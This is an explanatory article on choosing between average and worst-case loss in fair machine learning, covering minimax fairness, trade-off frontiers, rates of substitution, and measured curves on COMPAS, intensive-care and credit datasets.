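# Choosing between average and worst-case outcomes on a fairness frontier: rates of substitution and minimax fairness

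## What are the two goods, and what is the designer choosing between?

In machine learning, a trade-off between average and worst-case outcomes arises when a designer can improve a model for the people it serves worst only by making it somewhat worse on average. Researchers can compute which combinations of average and worst-case outcomes are achievable, but choosing among them is a moral decision because it depends on how much one badly served person's loss should weigh against many smaller losses. Economists and philosophers were debating that question long before machine learning.

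A model here is a rule that turns facts about a person into a prediction or a decision. A bank's model, for example, might estimate an applicant's chance of repayment from their income and past debts. The designer starts with a family of candidate rules, uses a computer to test them on past cases with known outcomes, and keeps one. To compare the rules, the designer uses a loss, a number for each person that is higher the worse the rule does on that person. For a salary forecast, the loss might be the squared gap between the forecast and the true salary. For a yes-or-no decision, it might be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

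### Reading loss as harm

A low loss is a moral good only if the loss measures something that matters to the person affected, and it is usually assumed to measure the harm the model does to them. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, build an economic theory of fair prediction in which the loss can mean either the inaccuracy of a decision or its harm. Their theorems hold under both interpretations, but how inaccurate a decision is can differ greatly from how much it harms the people it affects.

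In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022) assign illustrative values to a loan decision's outcomes for the applicant: +10 for a loan that the applicant repays, −5 for a loan that ends in default, −1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing someone who would not have. A plain error count treats the default and the wrongful refusal as one mistake each, but on these numbers the default hurts the applicant five times as much.

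The direction of an error also matters. Squared error is the same for a salary forecast that is 5,000 too high and one that is 5,000 too low, but an employee whose pay depends on the forecast will feel very differently about the two. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) therefore scores each person by a benefit that rises as the prediction exceeds what the person deserved. For yes-or-no decisions, the paper's conditions assign the highest benefit to an undeserving person who gets a yes. In the loan example that person is the defaulter, whom Hertweck and colleagues rank at the bottom. Both rankings can be right, because people may enjoy a prize they didn't deserve but suffer from a debt they can't repay. Prediction errors therefore can't be used to judge harm without knowing what the decision does to people.

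It also matters whose loss is being measured. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, put the lender's losses and the applicants' losses in separate tables, since a default loses the lender money while a refusal denies the applicant a loan. A model can do very well on the lender's table and badly on the applicants'. Measuring average and worst-case harm requires the applicants' table, along with the strong assumption that a unit of loss means the same for every applicant.

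### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose a model affects four people, and the designer has four candidates to choose from.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average loss A | Worst-case loss M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3.25 | 7 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Model 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose a model h gives n people the losses ℓ₁(h), …, ℓₙ(h). Its average loss is A(h) = [ℓ₁(h) + … + ℓₙ(h)] / n, and its worst-case loss is M(h) = max{ℓ₁(h), …, ℓₙ(h)}.

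A utilitarian designer minimises the sum of the losses, which is the same as minimising A because the number of people is the same under every model. This designer picks Model 1, under which Dev bears two thirds of all the harm. A Rawlsian designer minimises M and picks Model 3. Computer scientists call this rule minimax fairness, because it minimises a maximum. The name "Rawlsian" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, and it is a simplification because he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not about prediction errors. The two goods are a lower A, the utilitarian good, and a lower M, the Rawlsian good.

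The Rawlsian rule, taken strictly, depends only on the largest loss. If Ana's loss under Model 3 rose from 3 to 6, M would still be 6, so the rule would rate the model the same. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) makes the same point about groups. With more than two groups, there may be many minimax models that treat the remaining groups very differently. The paper proposes minimising the largest loss first, then minimising the second largest among the models that achieve that minimum.

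### Individuals or groups

Most work on minimax fairness takes the maximum over groups of people, not over individuals. The designer averages the losses within each group and then makes the largest average as small as possible. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) proposed this idea for classification, and *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gave algorithms for it. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026), which treats fair learning as a bargain among groups, calls this the Rawlsian solution, but it is Rawlsian only between groups, since averaging the losses within each group is utilitarian.

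The difference can change which model the designer chooses. Suppose Ana and Dev live in the countryside and Ben and Carla live in the city. The rural average is 4.5 under Models 1, 2 and 3, because Ana's loss rises by exactly as much as Dev's falls. The urban average rises from 1.5 to 2 to 3.5. A designer who looks at the largest group average has no reason to leave Model 1, but one who looks at the worst-off individual does, because Dev's loss is a quarter lower under Model 3.

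There are good reasons to measure outcomes by group. Hertweck and colleagues point out that most theories of justice concern individuals, while theories of discrimination concern socially salient groups, and a designer may be worried about discrimination in particular. Liang and colleagues open with a diagnostic algorithm that is right for 90% of one group of patients and 50% of another, a disparity that only a comparison of groups can show. Diana and colleagues show that a group's measured loss predicts its loss on new cases more reliably as the group grows, so the measure is least reliable for a single person. Still, even when the worst-off group's average loss is low, some members of every group may have terrible outcomes.

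### Equal losses are a different aim

Neither designer is trying to make losses equal. An egalitarian designer, who wants the smallest possible gap between people or groups, would choose Model 4, where the gap is zero and all four people are worse off than under Model 3. Philosophers call this levelling down.

The same thing happens with real models. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* reports that equalising group errors generally means raising some group's error with no benefit to any other, unless the lowest achievable error is the same for all groups. Diana and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Nearly every family in the data may be disadvantaged, so raising one group's error to match another's could harm families who are already disadvantaged.

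Martinez and colleagues proved that an equal-loss model is never better for any group than the minimax model. If every group has the same loss, that loss is also the model's maximum. The minimax model has the lowest possible maximum, so no group's loss under it can exceed that common figure. With only two groups, and with wasteful models excluded, the egalitarian and the Rawlsian choose the same model, which may be why people so often conflate the two aims. The aims have different effects in the lending model of Valdrighi and colleagues, where more weight on Rawlsian fairness never lowers any group's acceptance rate, while more weight on equality can lower the advantaged group's.

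### The frontier and the rate of substitution

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) explains trade-off curves with the example of a company that makes cars and planes from a fixed amount of steel. The curve shows the most planes the company can build for each number of cars. Points beyond the curve require more steel than the company has, and at points inside it the company wastes steel.

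The designer's version is a chart with average loss on the horizontal axis, worst-case loss on the vertical axis, and a dot for each available model. Both losses are lowest toward the bottom left, so the designer aims in that direction. The frontier is the lower-left edge of the dots, made up of the pairs (A, M) at which the designer cannot lower one loss without raising the other. It runs from the utilitarian's choice at the upper left to the Rawlsian's at the lower right. Models 1, 2 and 3 lie on the frontier, but Model 4 does not because Model 3 has a lower average loss and a lower worst-case loss.

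Martinez and colleagues use a wider notion of frontier, with a separate axis for each group's loss. Suppose one model gives two equal-sized groups losses of 1 and 10, and a second model gives them losses of 2 and 3. Both models can lie on the wider frontier, because each is better for one of the groups. On the chart of A against M, the second model is better on both measures, with an average loss of 2.5 rather than 5.5 and a maximum loss of 3 rather than 10.

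Sometimes the frontier is a single point, and the designer doesn't have to choose between the two goods. Liang and colleagues proved that if a model's inputs reveal which of two groups each person belongs to, one algorithm gives both groups the lowest loss those inputs allow. That algorithm satisfies both a utilitarian and a Rawlsian concerned with the worse-off group, though an egalitarian may still prefer one that makes the groups' losses more equal.

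Where there is a real choice, the frontier shows which outcomes are possible, but not which one the designer should want. The designer's preferences can be drawn on the same chart as indifference curves, each joining pairs of losses that the designer ranks equally. These curves slope downward because a designer who cares about both goods accepts a higher average loss only in return for a lower worst-case loss. The slope gives the rate of substitution r, the largest rise in average loss that the designer accepts for a one-unit fall in worst-case loss. With average loss on the horizontal axis, a designer with a very high r has nearly flat indifference curves, because they accept a large rise in average loss for a small fall in worst-case loss.

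In the table, moving from Model 1 to Model 2 lowers M by one unit and worsens A by 0.25. Moving from Model 2 to Model 3 lowers M by another unit but worsens A by 0.75. A designer whose r is 0.5 accepts the first trade but not the second, and so chooses Model 2, which neither a pure utilitarian nor a pure Rawlsian would choose.

### Rigobon's proposal

In 2023 Daniel Rigobon, who had computed such curves for several public datasets, suggested reading them the way an economist reads the curve for cars and planes. In this reading, the designer produces two goods, one utilitarian and one Rawlsian. A more flexible family of models is like a bigger factory, which can turn out more of both. The designer cannot choose which model to deploy from the shape of the frontier alone, just as the company cannot decide how many planes to build from the shape of its production curve. Designers also have to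 state how much utilitarian good they would give up for a given increase in Rawlsian good.

Such curves are more often described as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but on Rigobon's account both ends are fair, by different standards. Utilitarianism is a theory of distributive justice, as Rawls's is, and a designer who minimises average loss is acting on it even if they don't see the choice as an ethical one. Cooper and Abrams, whose critique Rigobon cites, complain that researchers constantly discuss the "cost of fairness" and almost never the cost of accuracy, so only fairness has to be justified. If both ends of the curve represent moral goods, the utilitarian end needs a defence as much as the Rawlsian end does.

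The redescription works only if loss means harm to the people the model is used to judge. Hertweck and colleagues draw a curve for German credit data with the bank's profit per customer on one axis and, on the other, the utility of whichever sex fares worse among those who repay. Most points on that curve lose the bank money. A bank that moves along it is trading its own interests against those of its borrowers, and calling the profit axis "utilitarian good" would present the bank's interest as the general good.

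Rigobon's sharpest criticism is of designers who treat maximum loss as a constraint. In Diana and colleagues' approach, for example, the designer fixes a cap γ, rules out every model under which some group's loss exceeds γ, and minimises average loss among the rest. The designer will not exceed the cap even slightly, however much doing so would reduce average loss. Rigobon argues that this effectively assumes an infinite rate of substitution between the two goods, and so leaves out most of what makes the choice interesting. Hertweck and colleagues had made a similar remark in a footnote, which describes maximising the position of the worst-off group as the extreme case of giving priority to the worse off, with infinite weight on that group.

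Heidari and colleagues compare two models. One gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8. The other gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3, an average of 1.0. They think the unequal model is plainly better. A designer with an infinite rate of substitution has to choose the equal one, giving up 0.2 of average benefit so that the worst-off person gets 0.02 more.

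## What does the trade-off curve look like, and how is it computed?

The shape of the frontier determines how much a designer's rate of substitution matters. On some datasets, a small increase in average loss helps the worst-served group a lot at first, but further gains require much larger increases. On others, the frontier is so short that a utilitarian and a Rawlsian would deploy nearly the same model. Most of the computed examples date from 2020 to 2023 and use small public datasets.

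### A learner and a regulator

Diana and colleagues find points on the frontier by running ordinary training many times with different weights on the groups, because even a simple family contains infinitely many models and a designer can't test them all. They describe this as a game between a learner, which trains the models, and a regulator, which sets the weights, though both are steps in a single program.

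Write Lₖ(h) for the average loss of group k under model h. To find the Rawlsian end of the frontier, the program works as follows:

1. The regulator gives each group a weight wₖ equal to its share of the population.
2. The learner finds the model h that minimises the weighted sum of group losses, Σ wₖLₖ(h). In the first round, this is the utilitarian's model.
3. The regulator multiplies each weight by exp(ηLₖ(h)), where η is a step size. Groups with higher losses gain weight relative to the others.
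4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, the program outputs a lottery over the T models, each with the same chance of being drawn.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size and only two models, P and Q.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average loss A | Worst-case loss M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| P half the time, Q half the time | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.40 |
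| P one time in five, Q otherwise | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The learner begins with P, which has the lower average loss. Group 2 has the higher loss under P, so its weight grows, and the learner switches to Q once that weight exceeds 60% of the total. Group 1 then has the higher loss, and its weight recovers. With η fixed at 1, the program settles into four rounds of Q for every round of P. This mix is the lottery in the last row, and its worst-case loss is lower than that of either model alone.

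To find the points between the two ends, the designer caps every group's loss at γ. The learner now minimises Σ (pₖ + μₖ)Lₖ(h), where pₖ is the group's population share and μₖ is an extra weight that starts at zero. After each round the regulator adds η(Lₖ(h) − γ) to μₖ, without letting μₖ fall below zero. A group over the cap gains weight, and a group under it gradually loses any extra weight it had.

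With a cap of 0.40 in the example, Group 2's loss is 0.10 above the cap under P and 0.10 below it under Q. The learner ends up using each model half the time, for an average loss of 0.325. Group 2's extra weight fluctuates around 0.25, which is the cap's shadow price, so raising the cap by 0.01 would lower average loss by 0.0025.

To trace the frontier, Diana and colleagues first run the minimax version to find the tightest cap any model can meet. The loosest cap worth trying is the largest group loss under the utilitarian's model. They then run the capped version for a series of caps between these two and join the results.

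With K groups and losses between 0 and 1, the minimax version of the algorithm is proven to come within ε of the best possible worst-case loss after ln K / (2ε²) rounds. For four groups and an ε of 0.1, that is about 70 rounds. The capped version's bound is (1/ε² + 2K)² / (4ε²), or about 290,000 rounds in the same example, though a run may need far fewer. Both proofs assume that the learner can always find the best model for the current weights. This is true for linear regression, but nobody has an efficient way to minimise the number of mistakes exactly. For yes-or-no predictions, the learner instead minimises a smooth substitute called log-loss, so the guarantee no longer applies to the number of mistakes.

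### Why randomising makes the curve convex

A convex frontier bows towards the bottom-left corner of the chart and has no dents. Allowing lotteries over models guarantees this shape. Suppose a lottery uses a model with losses (A₁, M₁) with probability p, and otherwise uses a model with losses (A₂, M₂). Its average loss is pA₁ + (1 − p)A₂. Its worst-case loss is at most pM₁ + (1 − p)M₂, since no group's loss exceeds M₁ under the first model or M₂ under the second. The lottery therefore lies on the straight line between the two models, or below it when different groups are worst off under the two models, as with P and Q.

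Because the frontier is convex, the rise in average loss required for each further one-unit fall in worst-case loss never gets smaller as the designer moves towards the Rawlsian end. The designer can therefore keep going until that rise reaches their rate r, knowing that no later step would require a smaller one.

Without lotteries, some search methods miss models that lie in a dent in the frontier. Suppose Model 2 in the earlier table had an average loss of 3.8 instead of 3.25. It would still be on the frontier, and a designer who minimised A with M capped at 7 would choose it. But a designer who minimised a weighted sum of A and M would never find it, because for any weights either Model 1 or Model 3 has a lower total. A coin toss between Models 1 and 3 removes the dent, because it has the same worst-case loss as Model 2, 7, and an average loss of only 3.5.

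The drawback is that these losses are only expected values. In the last row of the table above, Group 2 has an expected loss of 0.34, but its loss is 0.50 whenever the draw selects P. If the program draws a new model for every applicant, two people with identical files can get different decisions, which they may well consider unfair.

Martinez and colleagues get a convex frontier without a lottery. They assume the family of models is flexible enough that, for any two models in it, every weighted average of their predictions is also produced by some model in the family. With squared error and similar losses, a group's loss under the averaged predictions is never higher than the same weighted average of its losses under the two models. They argue that large neural networks nearly satisfy the assumption.

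Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) proved in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* that a policymaker who trades profit against social welfare faces diminishing returns, as happens when trading average against worst-case loss. Using data on roughly 40,000 YouTube videos, they found that a recommender could substantially raise the average quality of the videos it promotes while giving up almost no user engagement.

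### Measured curves for groups

Many of the experiments use COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether someone will reoffend within two years. Diana and colleagues used 4,904 of these records and protected groups defined by race and by sex at the same time. Their minimax model's group errors ranged from 0.295 to about 0.325. The same kind of classifier, trained to equalise errors, had an error between 0.38 and 0.39 for every group. Equalising errors therefore only levelled down, leaving every group with a higher error than the worst-served group had under the minimax model.

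There is a real trade-off when the designer caps false positives, which here are predictions that someone will reoffend when they won't. Diana and colleagues single these out because they can lead to wrongful imprisonment. Under the model with the lowest overall error, the highest false-positive rate in any group is about 0.37. Tightening the cap to 0.05 raises overall error to 0.39, and tightening it to zero raises overall error to 0.44. Between those two caps, overall error rises by about as much as the cap falls.

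Earlier reductions in the false positive rate raised overall error much less. If overall error started at around 0.3, as the group errors in the other COMPAS experiment suggest, then lowering the false positive rate from 0.37 to 0.05 added roughly 0.3 units of overall error per unit of reduction. A designer whose rate of substitution is 0.5 would accept most of that reduction but refuse the last part. A model can always reach zero false positives by predicting that nobody will reoffend, so the far end of this curve has little appeal for anyone who wants useful predictions. The two axes also measure different things, since overall error includes false negatives and the cap does not.

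Diana and colleagues found convex curves on other data too. In one dataset, the task is to predict rates of violent crime in 1,594 American communities. At the minimax end of the curve, the largest group error was slightly under 0.02. Three of the racial groups had nearly equal errors, and mostly white communities had a slightly lower error. Such ties are common at the minimax end because, as long as one group alone is worst off, the designer can usually lower its error a little by raising another group's. This stops only when another group becomes equally badly off.

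Martinez and colleagues earlier reported results that give a rough estimate of the trade-off along the frontier. In one experiment, they predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. They divided patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died, because ordinary training gave very poor predictions for the patients who died. In another, they classified images of skin lesions, with each diagnosis as a group. They compared ordinary training with minimax training and with balanced training, which samples every group equally often. The loss for the skin images is the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth and ranges from 0 to 2.

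| Data and measure | Training | Average | Worst group | Average given up per unit gained by the worst group, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, accuracy (%) | Ordinary | 89.5 | 19.0 | |
| | Balanced | 79.4 | 66.8 | 0.21 |
| | Minimax | 76.2 | 72.6 | 0.55 |
| Skin lesions, Brier score | Ordinary | 0.31 | 1.38 | |
| | Balanced | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| | Minimax | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

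Both datasets fit the convex pattern. The first step sacrifices little average performance for each point the worst group gains, and the second sacrifices more. The figures in the last column are only approximate, because the balanced model may lie off the frontier. For the skin images, the worst group's final gain of 0.08 is also not much larger than the variation between training runs. The first steps are large enough that this uncertainty hardly affects them. In intensive care, even a designer who would give up only one point of average accuracy for every four points gained by the worst group would reject ordinary training.

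### Measured curves for individuals

Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, looked at the worst-off individual instead of the worst-off group. He minimised an objective that moves from the average loss to the maximum loss as a tilt parameter λ goes from near 0 towards infinity, and recorded both losses at each value of λ. He did this for five datasets: COMPAS, a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, incomes from the US census, credit card defaults in Taiwan, and the crime data for American communities.

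With logistic regression, a simple standard method, the trade-off was clearest for COMPAS and the crime data. On the crime data, average loss ranged from about 0.016 to 0.020 and maximum loss from about 0.2 to 0.6, so average loss rose by around 0.01 for each unit that the maximum fell. Because the average is taken over all communities, with 1,600 of them this means adding around 16 units to the total loss to reduce the loss of the worst-off community by one unit.

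On the other three datasets, raising λ did little for the worst-off person, and on the credit card data it barely changed either loss. Those datasets may still offer a trade-off. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. A model that predicts one half for everyone then gives each person a loss of exactly 0.25, while the maximum losses on the credit card chart are between about 0.8 and 1. So models with a far lower maximum loss exist, and a large enough λ would lead to them.

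A model that predicts a default probability of one half for everyone is useless for telling borrowers apart, but a strict Rawlsian, who wants to minimize the largest individual loss, may have no better option. Suppose two people have identical records and only one of them defaults. Any model must give both the same probability p, so their squared-error losses are p² and (1 − p)², and the larger is at least 0.25. Predicting one half for everyone gives each person a loss of exactly 0.25, so no model can have a lower maximum.

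The method can also miss the frontier slightly, as Rigobon notes, because the tilted objective depends on everyone's loss, not just the average and the maximum. For example, suppose one model gives three people losses of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 0.5, 2.75 and 2.75. Both models have an average loss of 2, but the second has the lower maximum, so it is better on the chart of A against M. But with λ set to 1, the first model scores better on the tilted objective.

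Rigobon then replaced logistic regression with neural networks of one to four layers. On COMPAS, the extra layers hardly changed the average loss, but at the same average loss the networks could reach a much lower maximum loss. He suggests that more complex models may bring larger returns in Rawlsian good than in utilitarian good. But he measured these losses on the same people he used for training, and a deep network can memorise unusual cases, so some of the gain may disappear when the model is used on new people.

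Helping the worst-off individual did not necessarily help the worst-off group. When Rigobon averaged the COMPAS losses by race, a higher λ made the groups more equal by making all of them worse off, so both the average and the maximum group loss rose.

### Balanced and skewed inputs

The experiments don't explain why one dataset has a long frontier and another a short one. Liang and colleagues partly explain this with a theorem about two groups, in a paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in May 2026. They plot one group's error on each axis and mark the errors of two models, the one that is best for Group 1 and the one that is best for Group 2. The two groups' errors are equal along the diagonal.

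The inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best model, which puts the two points on opposite sides of the diagonal. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both models. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) restates the theorem that the frontier's form depends only on whether the inputs are balanced or skewed. With balanced inputs, the frontier runs from one group's best point to the other's, and each move along it helps one group and hurts the other. With skewed inputs, it continues past the disadvantaged group's best point, and along this extra part both groups' errors rise while the gap between them narrows.

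Moving along that last stretch makes both the average and the maximum worse, so only an egalitarian would enter it. The theorem helps a designer choosing between A and M by locating the Rawlsian end. With balanced inputs, the minimax model lies where the frontier crosses the diagonal, so the two groups have equal errors. With skewed inputs, it is the best model for the disadvantaged group, which still has the higher error. A remaining gap between two groups is therefore not evidence that the designer neglected the worse-off one.

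Liang and colleagues applied this to the records of 48,784 hospital patients, using models that predict who will have very heavy health needs. The best model they found for Black patients had an error of 4.2% for Black patients and 1.9% for White patients. The best model for White patients had errors of 4.9% and 1.8%. The inputs are skewed, because White patients have the lower error under both models. The choice between A and M also matters little here, because switching models changes each group's error by less than one percentage point. The main disagreement on these data is over whether to accept higher errors for everyone in order to narrow the gap.

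A second dataset covers about 100,000 records of patients with diabetes, with men and women as the groups. Liang and colleagues found an error of about 39% for both groups, whether they used the best model for men or the best model for women, so all the designers would make practically the same choice. These are estimates from samples, and *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies how far limited data can distort such a frontier.

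### When there is nothing to choose

Average-loss training and minimax training sometimes produce the same model. Martinez and colleagues derive two conditions under which this happens, for designers with unlimited data and a fully flexible family of models. With squared error, a group's loss is then the sum of two parts. One is noise that no model can remove. The other is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the best prediction for that group. If group a has weight wₐ, the best overall prediction for someone with inputs x is

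h(x) = Σ wₐ p(x|a) p(y|x,a) / Σ wₐ p(x|a),

where p(x|a) is how common those inputs are in group a, and p(y|x,a) is the chance of outcome y for a member of group a who has them. The model is a compromise between the groups' own best predictions.

Suppose 80% of the applicants with a certain credit file repay in Group 1 and 60% in Group 2, and the file is equally common in both. With equal weights, the model predicts 70% and misses each group's true rate by 10 points. If the designer gives Group 2 three times the weight, the model predicts 65%, which is 5 points off for Group 2 and 15 points off for Group 1. The trade-off between the groups comes entirely from files like this one, where the repayment rate differs by group.

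The trade-off disappears if the inputs already contain everything relevant, so that knowing a person's group would not improve the prediction. It also disappears if the inputs almost reveal the group, because then hardly anyone from the other group has the same inputs and predictions need not compromise between groups. This is close to the result of Liang and colleagues, described earlier, for inputs that identify each person's group. In both cases the frontier shrinks to a single point, although the groups may still have unequal losses because one is noisier than the other. Restricting the family of models can bring the trade-off back, since a straight-line formula may not fit both groups even when the inputs would allow it.

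The two kinds of training can also coincide under a weaker condition. If the utilitarian's model already gives its worst-served group the lowest loss that any available model could, no available model has a lower maximum group loss. A designer can check this by training a model on that group alone and comparing the losses. Han and colleagues calculate this kind of benchmark for every group in their bargaining method.

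The census income data come close to satisfying the condition. Martinez and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression was right for 80.5% of men and 92.3% of women, and that minimax training changed these figures only to 81.0% and 91.9%. Men are the worse-served group and make up 68% of the sample, so any method that minimises average loss already mainly reduces their errors. This probably explains why minimax training improved their accuracy so little. In the intensive care data, by contrast, some groups made up as little as 0.4% of patients, which is so small that average-loss training can almost ignore them.

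### How decisions change the curve

All of these frontiers describe a fixed population, but a lender's decisions change who applies later. In 2026, Valdrighi and colleagues computed curves that account for this. They plot the lender's loss against the loss of the worse-off applicant group, and trace the curve by minimising a weighted sum of the two. They then assume that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, and recalculate both losses for the population that each policy produces.

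Some policies that were on the frontier before deployment drop off it afterwards, because a policy with more weight on fairness is then at least as good for both sides and better for one. If a default costs the lender 4 and a repaid loan earns it 1, the lender breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. Lending to someone just below that point costs almost nothing today. If applicants at the break-even point tend to return as better customers after a loan than after a refusal, the later gain outweighs the cost. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, in this case, every fairness weight below some positive threshold is a mistake even from the lender's point of view.

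They found the same thing using FICO credit scores when they counted the lender's gains and losses only on the loans it made. When they penalised the lender for every wrong prediction, including refusing people who would have repaid, some of the lender's improvement could come from applicants becoming less creditworthy.

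## Which preferences settle the choice of a point?

Computing a frontier doesn't require a view on how much the worst-off should count. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), a study of yes-or-no decisions about people in different groups, finds that the frontier's location depends only on the population, the utility functions and the chosen measure of fairness. It is the same whether the designer adjusts the data, the training or the finished model's outputs. The simplest preference that can settle the choice of a point is a rate of substitution r that is constant across the chart.

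### Stopping where the cost equals the rate

A designer with a constant rate ranks models by A + rM and chooses the lowest total. Suppose the frontier is a smooth convex curve, and let A(M) be the lowest average loss attainable when the worst-case loss is M. The designer minimises A(M) + rM, and at the minimum the derivative is zero:

dA/dM + r = 0, or −dA/dM = r.

The quantity −dA/dM is the increase in A per unit reduction in M along the frontier, and the designer chooses the point where it equals their rate of substitution. On the chart, a straight indifference line just touches the frontier at this point. Convexity guarantees that the point is a minimum.

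On the curve A(M) = 0.10 + 2.5(0.40 − M)², average loss A depends on worst-case loss M, which ranges from 0.20 to 0.40. The increase in average loss per unit reduction in M is 5(0.40 − M), which rises from 0 at the utilitarian end to 1 at the Rawlsian end. A designer whose rate is 0.5 stops at M = 0.30, where average loss is 0.125. A designer whose rate is 3 would accept a larger increase than the curve ever requires, so they choose its end point, M = 0.20. Economists call this a corner solution. Nobody with a positive rate stays at the utilitarian end of this curve, because the first small improvement for the worst-off barely raises average loss.

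In practice a designer may have only a handful of models to compare. Here are three.

| Model | A | M | Cost of the step from the row above | A + rM if r = 0.1 | A + rM if r = 1 | A + rM if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.40 | | **0.14** | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Y | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.15 | **0.42** | 1.02 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.226 | 0.46 | **0.98** |

Moving from X to Y adds 0.02 to average loss and cuts worst-case loss by 0.10, which is 0.2 units of average loss added per unit of worst-case loss removed. Moving from Y to Z adds 0.08 and cuts only 0.04, a ratio of 2. A designer whose rate of substitution is below 0.2 picks X, one whose rate is between 0.2 and 2 picks Y, and one whose rate is above 2 picks Z. At exactly 0.2 or 2, the designer is indifferent between the two neighbouring models.

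Because these ranges are wide, a designer who is unsure of their rate may still know which model to deploy. Two designers with rates of 0.3 and 1.8 disagree a great deal about how much the worst-off matter, but they deploy the same model. For the same reason, a designer's choice reveals little about their rate. Someone who deploys Z may have a rate of 3 or a million, and someone who deploys X may still care a little about the worst-off. A choice on a smooth frontier reveals more. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* proves, for two groups with balanced inputs, that each point on such a frontier corresponds to exactly one weighting of the groups' losses.

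The choice also depends on which models the designer sees. If the designer sees only the utilitarian model X and the minimax model Z, moving from X to Z gives up 0.10 of the average outcome to gain 0.14 in the worst case, a rate of about 0.71. A designer whose rate is 1 then deploys Z and one whose rate is 0.5 deploys X, although both would have preferred Y.

### What the rate means for each person

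A rate of 2 may sound moderate, but it gives the worst-off far more than twice the weight of other people. Average loss already includes the losses of the worst-off, and r adds to the weight they have there. Suppose the worst-off group is a share p of the population, with average loss M, and everyone else has average loss B. Then A = pM + (1 − p)B, and

A + rM = (p + r)M + (1 − p)B.

Dividing each group's coefficient by its share of the population gives the weight on one member. This weight is 1 + r/p for someone in the worst-off group, where r is the rate of substitution and p is that group's share, and 1 for anyone else. If the worst-off group is a tenth of the population, a rate of 2 gives each of its members 21 times the weight of someone outside it.

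The weight a designer gives the worst-off group can also be worked out from the available models. If ten people out of 100 are in the worst-off group under all three models, moving from X to Y lowers the ten people's total loss by 1 and raises the other ninety's by 3. Moving from Y to Z lowers the ten people's total by 0.4 and raises the others' by 8.4, or 21 units of added loss for each unit removed. So a designer who deploys Y is weighting each worst-off person between 3 and 21 times as heavily as anyone else.

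The smaller the worst-off group, the larger the multiple. In the intensive care data described earlier, some groups made up only 0.4% of patients. If a group that small were the worst-off, a rate of 0.25 would give each member more than 60 times the weight of a patient outside the group. If the worst-off is one individual among 1,000, a rate of 1 gives that person 1,001 times the weight of anyone else. The same rate can therefore imply a different moral view when a designer applies it to another population, or to individuals instead of groups. It may be easier to choose the multiple first and calculate the rate from it. Someone who thinks a worst-off person should count w times as much as another person can set r = p(w − 1). For w = 5, that gives a rate of 0.4 when the group is a tenth of the population, and 0.04 when it is a hundredth.

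The formula holds only while the same group stays worst off. If another group becomes worst off further along the frontier, that group's share replaces p. If two groups tie for worst off, they split the extra weight.

Many researchers use two weights that add up to one. Rigobon, for instance, relates the tilted objective to γA + (1 − γ)M, where γ is a weight, not a cap. Dividing by γ gives a rate of (1 − γ)/γ, so equal weights mean a rate of 1. Work on allocating resources often uses total utility instead of the average. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) considers the sum of (1 − λ) times total utility and λ times the lowest utility, which gives the worst-off person a weight of 1 and everyone else 1 − λ. With λ at one half, the worst-off person counts twice as much as anyone else. With equal weights on the average and the minimum, the worst-off of 1,000 people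 counts 1,001 times as much. Chen (2022), in *Fairness Methods in Optimization and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that nobody knows how much extra weight is appropriate. Converting λ into a multiple doesn't answer that objection, but it puts the question in terms that people outside the field could judge.

### Rates depend on how the second good is defined

Worst-case loss, M, equals average loss, A, plus the gap between them, G. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) uses this identity to rewrite the Rawlsian objective as the sum of an efficiency measure and a fairness measure. A designer might prefer to make a small gap, rather than a low worst-case loss, the second goal and minimise A + sG, where s is the increase in average loss they would accept to reduce the gap by one unit.

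Since A + rM = (1 + r)A + rG, the two designers agree when s = r/(1 + r). The steps on the menu raise average loss by 1/6 and 2/3 per unit reduction in the gap, compared with 0.2 and 2 per unit reduction in worst-case loss, though the models are the same. As r grows without limit, s approaches 1. A pure Rawlsian therefore has an infinite rate if the second good is low worst-case loss, and a rate of 1 if it is a small gap.

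If s is above 1, writing the objective in terms of A and M gives average loss a negative weight. A designer with this objective would prefer a higher average loss even if the worst-off gained nothing from it, which is levelling down.

### Rates that change

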